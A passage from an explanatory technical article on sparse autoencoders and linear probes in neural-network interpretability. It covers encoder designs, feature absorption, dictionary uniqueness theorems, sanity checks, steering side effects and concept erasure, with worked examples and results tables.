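where the columns of W are the probe vectors, c holds one constant per latent, and σ sets most readings to zero. It may be a ReLU, a JumpReLU (which also zeroes positive readings below a learned threshold) or TopK, which keeps only the k largest readings. The autoencoder then rebuilds f as Dh, where the columns of D are the learned directions.

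In a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU or JumpReLU, each latent is a linear probe with a threshold, so the worst-case limits on linear readout apply to it. TopK compares latents with each other, but it keeps the wrong one if interference raises an inactive feature's score above an active one's. Vompa therefore places all three encoders in the same regime as linear probes.

The alternative is to subtract what has been found and then read again. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, build an autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that does this one feature at a time. Take the two directions with a cosine of 0.5 again, and let z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.4. The readings along a₁ and a₂ are

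1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.9.

Matching pursuit picks feature 1, which has the larger reading, and subtracts 1.2a₁. This leaves −0.2a₁ + 0.4a₂, whose reading along a₂ is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. The estimate for feature 2 moves from 0.9 to 0.3, much closer to the true value of 0.4.

For any cosine c, the second reading is

a₂ · (f − (a₁ · f)a₁) = (a₂ − c a₁) · f,

which is 1 − c² times the reading along b₂, the probe vector that ignores feature 1. With only two features, a one-step encoder could have used b₁ and b₂ from the start. When there are more features than dimensions, no fixed vector can cancel all the others, but matching pursuit only has to cancel the few it has found on this input. Each reading is linear, and the nonlinearity comes from choosing what to subtract.

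Vompa uses iterative hard thresholding instead. It starts from the one-step readings, computes the part of f that they don't reconstruct, corrects all the estimates together, and keeps the k largest. The table shows both methods on the example, where the true values are (1, 0.4), with k = 2 and full-size corrections.

| Step | Matching pursuit | Iterative thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.9) |
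| 1 | (1.2, 0) | (0.75, 0.3) |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.3) | (1.05, 0.53) |
| 3 | (1.05, 0.3) | (0.94, 0.38) |

The third step of matching pursuit selects feature 1 again, because each subtraction makes the remainder orthogonal only to the direction just used. Matching pursuit takes at least one step per active feature, whereas the number of thresholding steps doesn't depend on how many features are active.

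### What the extra steps gain

Vompa compared the encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active latents. The added loss is how much worse the model performs when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

| Encoder | CLIP, R² | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (TopK) | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Thresholding, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
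| Thresholding, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both iterative methods helped on CLIP, but only matching pursuit clearly helped on Qwen3-4B, where longer thresholding made results worse. Vompa attributes this to a few very large values that dominate the language model's activations, which a greedy method removes first. R² on Qwen3-4B was 0.999 for every encoder even though the added loss differed threefold, so R² is a poor measure of encoder quality there. The iterative methods also need more computation. Each thresholding step takes about as much as a full pass of the one-step autoencoder, and 32 steps of matching pursuit take about as much as 16 such passes.

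Costa and colleagues' matching pursuit autoencoders achieved higher R² than standard ones with the same number of active latents on four vision models. Their dictionaries contained more overlap overall, but the directions chosen for any one input overlapped less. Extra steps never made the reconstruction worse, while TopK autoencoders could get worse when the researchers allowed more active latents than in training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar benefits in a small test on handwritten digits. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their autoencoder is better in general. Matching pursuit is greedy, so an early mistake can make later choices worse, and it suits features that successive subtractions can separate.

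Some of the error that one-step autoencoders leave may come from combinations of features. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) predicted this error in a language model from the latents and their products. The prediction reduced the error by 23%, but weighted sums of the latents made up 95.5% of the correction and products only 4.5%.

### Hedging, absorption and new combinations

Better encoding doesn't help if the dictionary itself is wrong, and correlated features can make it wrong even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose an autoencoder has a latent for feature 1 and none for feature 2, and that this latent is active exactly when feature 1 is. The direction that rebuilds f with the least squared error is then

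a₁ + [Cov(z₁, z₂)/Var(z₁)] a₂.

In the earlier example, where feature 2 occurs in 80% of texts with feature 1 and 30% of those without it, the mixed direction is a₁ + 0.5a₂, the difference of class means. Researchers call this mixing "hedging", and it is the best the autoencoder can do with too few latents.

Absorption happens because sparse autoencoders are trained to use few latents per input. A text about a dog is also about a pet, so its activation vector contains a_pet + a_dog. Two separate latents can reconstruct this sum, but so can one latent whose direction is the sum. The second solution uses one fewer active latent, and the "pet" latent then doesn't activate on texts about dogs. A researcher who uses that latent to detect pets would miss those texts.

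*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows this in autoencoders trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers. With 512 latents, the latent for "begins with a" was active on 96% of the inputs that begin with "ab". With 2,048 latents, this fell to 24%, and the direction of a separate "ab" latent mixed "ab" with "a". With 131,072 latents, it rose back to 95%. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest, so the main cause seems to be too tight a limit on active latents.

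Costa and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on an artificial hierarchy of 20 features. Two standard designs absorbed parent features into their children. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which is designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but introduced negative overlaps between siblings. The fourth, which uses matching pursuit, recovered both the separation between levels and the structure among siblings when siblings overlapped little or moderately. With stronger overlap it recovered both less well, and in the most extreme cases it kept the levels apart but lost structure among the siblings.

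Correlation also matters when features meet in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained autoencoders on data in which, for example, features 1 and 2 occur together and so do 2 and 3, then tested them on 1 and 3. The autoencoders recovered the features poorly. One would suspect the one-step encoder, and Vompa does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked by replacing the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves

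minimize ½‖f − Dh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

from scratch for each input. With the true directions in D, recovery was nearly perfect. With the autoencoder's own dictionary, FISTA didn't close the gap, because many learned directions were far from the true ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the dictionary was the main problem in these experiments. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary found better directions when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, FISTA with a learned dictionary still beat TopK autoencoders on all eight probing datasets.

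### What an encoder can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a duality between encoders and data. Every encoder determines the shape of the region where a latent can be active, and a latent can match a feature exactly only if the feature occupies a region of that shape. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these autoencoders assume that features are linearly separable. TopK assumes that features differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

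In the four-point example, texts that mention a country lie at −1 and +1. Any half-line that contains both points also contains −3 or +3, so no ReLU latent on this axis can be active only for texts that mention a country. Hindupur and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with clusters at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score (which combines false positives and misses; 1 is perfect) of 1 for a separable cluster but at most 0.5 for a non-separable one.

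SpaDE is an encoder designed around distances, in which each latent has a reference point and activates for inputs near it. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. It also had the most specific latents on activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and from an image model. It isn't the right choice everywhere, because it relies on distance to separate the features, can split one feature into needlessly narrow latents, and was tested only on mutually exclusive features.

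TopK failed a different test, which used clusters that spread over 6 to 126 dimensions. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more latents than the cluster had dimensions.

Autoencoders based on directions and those based on points represent different shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that sums of directions with positive weights fill an unbounded cone, while weighted averages of points stay inside a bounded shape. For the circle of weekdays, a direction-based autoencoder looks for directions that span the circle's plane, and a point-based one looks for reference points around the circle.

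### Scores without the right directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders' failures often don't show in their scores. Its first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable and a one-step encoder was enough to learn the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them for the most common features.

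This is a hard test because, by the earlier formula, the interference has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, against a signal of 1. But real layers may be no easier, and nobody knows their true directions.

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could barely learn. One version kept its rebuilding directions at their random starting values, another did the same for the reading vectors, and a third could change each direction only while its cosine with the random start stayed at 0.8 or above. The constrained versions came close to the fully trained ones on every measure:

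| Measure | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Latents match a description in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is only partly random, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting vector, which is large in a layer with 2,304 dimensions. The result shows that good scores on these four measures are weak evidence that the network itself uses these directions, though it doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

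### Whether the directions are unique

Before asking whether an autoencoder has found the right directions, one has to ask whether there is a single right set. Without further assumptions there isn't. For any invertible matrix M,

f = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z),

so AM is another dictionary that fits equally well. Sparsity removes most of these alternatives, since M⁻¹z usually has many more nonzero entries than z. It isn't always enough. Three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees satisfy a₁ + a₃ = a₂, so an input with features 1 and 3 looks exactly like one with feature 2.

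Peng and colleagues ask when the set is unique. They make these assumptions:

- Every activation vector is exactly Az, with no negative values in z and at most K active features.
- For some fixed γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different lists of K features then always give different activation vectors, which the example in the plane violates.
- Every set of K features occurs together, with values varied enough to fill the whole space that their directions span.

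Under these assumptions, the M features in z are called "atomic". Dictionaries are compared by size (the number of directions) and description length (the largest number of directions that any input needs). By the first theorem, no dictionary meeting the same conditions can describe all inputs exactly with a description length below K, and any with fewer than M directions has a description length of at least 2K. A dictionary with size M and description length K must be A itself, apart from the order of the directions. For example, with 100,000 features and 20 active, a dictionary with one direction fewer would have a description length of at least 40 instead of 20.

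One illustration is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, the person also needs a word for "no sidewalk". This vocabulary has two words, as does one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one.

The theorem allows other dictionaries larger than M, as long as they don't shorten the description. Its last assumption is very strong, because many features of text exclude each other. The theorem also concerns the worst-case input, while training minimizes average error, so absorption can improve the training objective.

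A second theorem is closer to practice. It covers autoencoders that are too small, trained on one particular distribution, and within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Such an autoencoder finds feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. Larger autoencoders should therefore find a growing list that starts with the most common features. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, it covers a number of features proportional to √m, though in simulations the autoencoders found many more. It fits the tests of Korznikov and colleagues with unequal frequencies, in which the autoencoders found the common features. The designs that found almost nothing when frequencies were equal don't contradict it, because their error was far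 from the lowest possible.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of five larger autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components computed from the same collections shared at most 15%. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never match this well, so the matches reflect some stable structure. They don't show that the model uses these directions, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the activations inside a text-generating model.

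Hierarchies weaken uniqueness even in the theory. If "dog" (j) is active only when "pet" (i) is, then for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Both sides use the same number of directions, and these are active on the same texts, but the direction for "dog" differs. The theory therefore determines when each latent should be active, but not the direction of the child latent, "dog".

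Among the latents that Peng and colleagues chose as detectors of prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine between learned directions was 0.144 in the autoencoder with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Much of the overlap in the smaller autoencoder probably came from mixing the parent into each child rather than from the embedding model.

### Side effects of steering

Suppose a researcher steers by adding αa₁ to the activation vector, where α is the strength. The value of feature 1 rises by α and the value of feature 2 stays the same. But a later layer that reads feature 2 along a₂ gets

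a₂ · (f + αa₁) = a₂ · f + αc,

so at a cosine of 0.5 the reading of feature 2 rises half as much as that of feature 1. A layer that reads along b₂ sees no change. The side effect thus depends on the later layers as well as on the two directions.

Steering with a₁ − c a₂ instead leaves the reading along a₂ unchanged, because the two vectors are orthogonal. But it lowers the value of feature 2 by αc, so the reading along b₂ falls. Unless c is zero, no vector that raises feature 1 leaves both readings unchanged. Correlation between the features is a separate problem, because it makes a difference-of-means vector contain some of feature 2, and steering with that vector changes feature 2's actual value.

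In a layer with many features, small overlaps can add up to a large disturbance. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 512 dimensions, a push of strength α along one feature's direction changes the reading of every other feature by a random amount with standard deviation α/√512. At α = 1 the standard deviation is 0.04, and a threshold of 0.5 filters out the disturbance. At α = 5 it is 0.22, and about 1,200 inactive features cross the threshold. At α = 10, about 13,000 do. Under these assumptions, side effects are negligible up to some strength and then grow very quickly.

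Measurements on language models show that steering one behaviour can change others, though they don't isolate overlapping feature directions as the cause. The benchmark *SteeringControl* (2025) compares five steering methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It tests steering that targets bias, harmful output or hallucination, and also measures untargeted behaviours such as sycophancy. The size of the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, and some combinations had severe ones.

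In a smaller example, Claflin fixed one latent, derived from combinations of features, at several values and recorded the model's scores for formal and casual words with strong or weak emotion. The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal or casual (p = 0.027), so it can't be described as separate effects on emotion and formality. He chose this latent from 7,500 because it responded strongly to both properties, so the result shows that such interactions occur but not how common they are.

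The targeted-edit benchmark that Korznikov and colleagues report tests whether an edit is precise. The constrained autoencoders did as well on it as the fully trained ones, so a precise edit is not good evidence that the autoencoder has learned the network's own direction for a feature.

### Removing all linear information

Concept erasure tries to make a feature unreadable, for example to stop a classifier from using a person's gender. The section on two features on one axis gave the central result of *LEACE*: if the classes have equal average activation vectors, no linear predictor beats a constant guess on any convex loss. *LEACE* also gives the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no feature it is

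f → f − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where δ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance of the activations and μ is their overall average. The fraction is a reading along the corrected probe vector, and the edit subtracts that reading along the difference of means.

The two-feature example shows why both vectors are needed. If the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, the formula removes the variation in z₁ and leaves feature 2 alone. Deleting everything along a₁ also erases feature 1, but shrinks feature 2's direction to 0.87 of its length. Deleting everything along the probe vector b₁ does not erase feature 1, because it leaves (z₂ + 0.5z₁)a₂. If each feature is present in half of the inputs, this remainder still predicts feature 1 with an AUC of 0.75.

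When the features are correlated, even the best linear edit must change feature 2, because feature 2 is evidence about feature 1. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution used to compute the averages.

The guarantee says nothing about nonlinear probes. Let z be 0 or 1, let s be a random sign, and let the activation vector be

f = (z, s(1 + 2z)).

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the average of the first depends on whether a feature is present. The second number is −1 or +1 without the feature and −3 or +3 with it, so its average is 0 in both cases. The *LEACE* edit makes the first number constant and leaves the second unchanged. No linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess. But the square of the second number is 1 without the feature and 9 with it, so a threshold of 5 on the square recovers the feature without error. A monitor built on a linear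 probe can therefore miss a feature that is present.

Marks's exclusive-or experiment is a similar case from a language model. After he made "not" unreadable to linear probes, its exclusive-or with "Alice" was still readable. Multiplying that reading by a reading of "Alice" would recover "not".

Linear erasure can be extended to nonlinear functions of the activations, such as their squares and products. In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues did this with a kernel, which represents a large set of such functions. They searched for an edit that would stop any linear predictor on those functions from finding the concept. The edit worked against probes with the same kernel, but other nonlinear probes could still recover the concept. They concluded that completely removing a nonlinearly encoded concept was an open problem.

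Erasing a feature against one kernel may not protect it against another, as an example with a single variable x shows. When the feature is absent, suppose x is −1 or +1 with equal probability. When it is present, x is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so under a convex loss a quadratic predictor does no better than a constant guess. But (x² − 1)² separates the classes perfectly, because it is 0 without the feature and 1 or 9 with it.

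To stop every possible probe from detecting a feature, an edit would have to give the activations the same distribution with and without the feature, not just the same averages and variances. Such an edit would also remove some information about any other feature correlated with the erased one.
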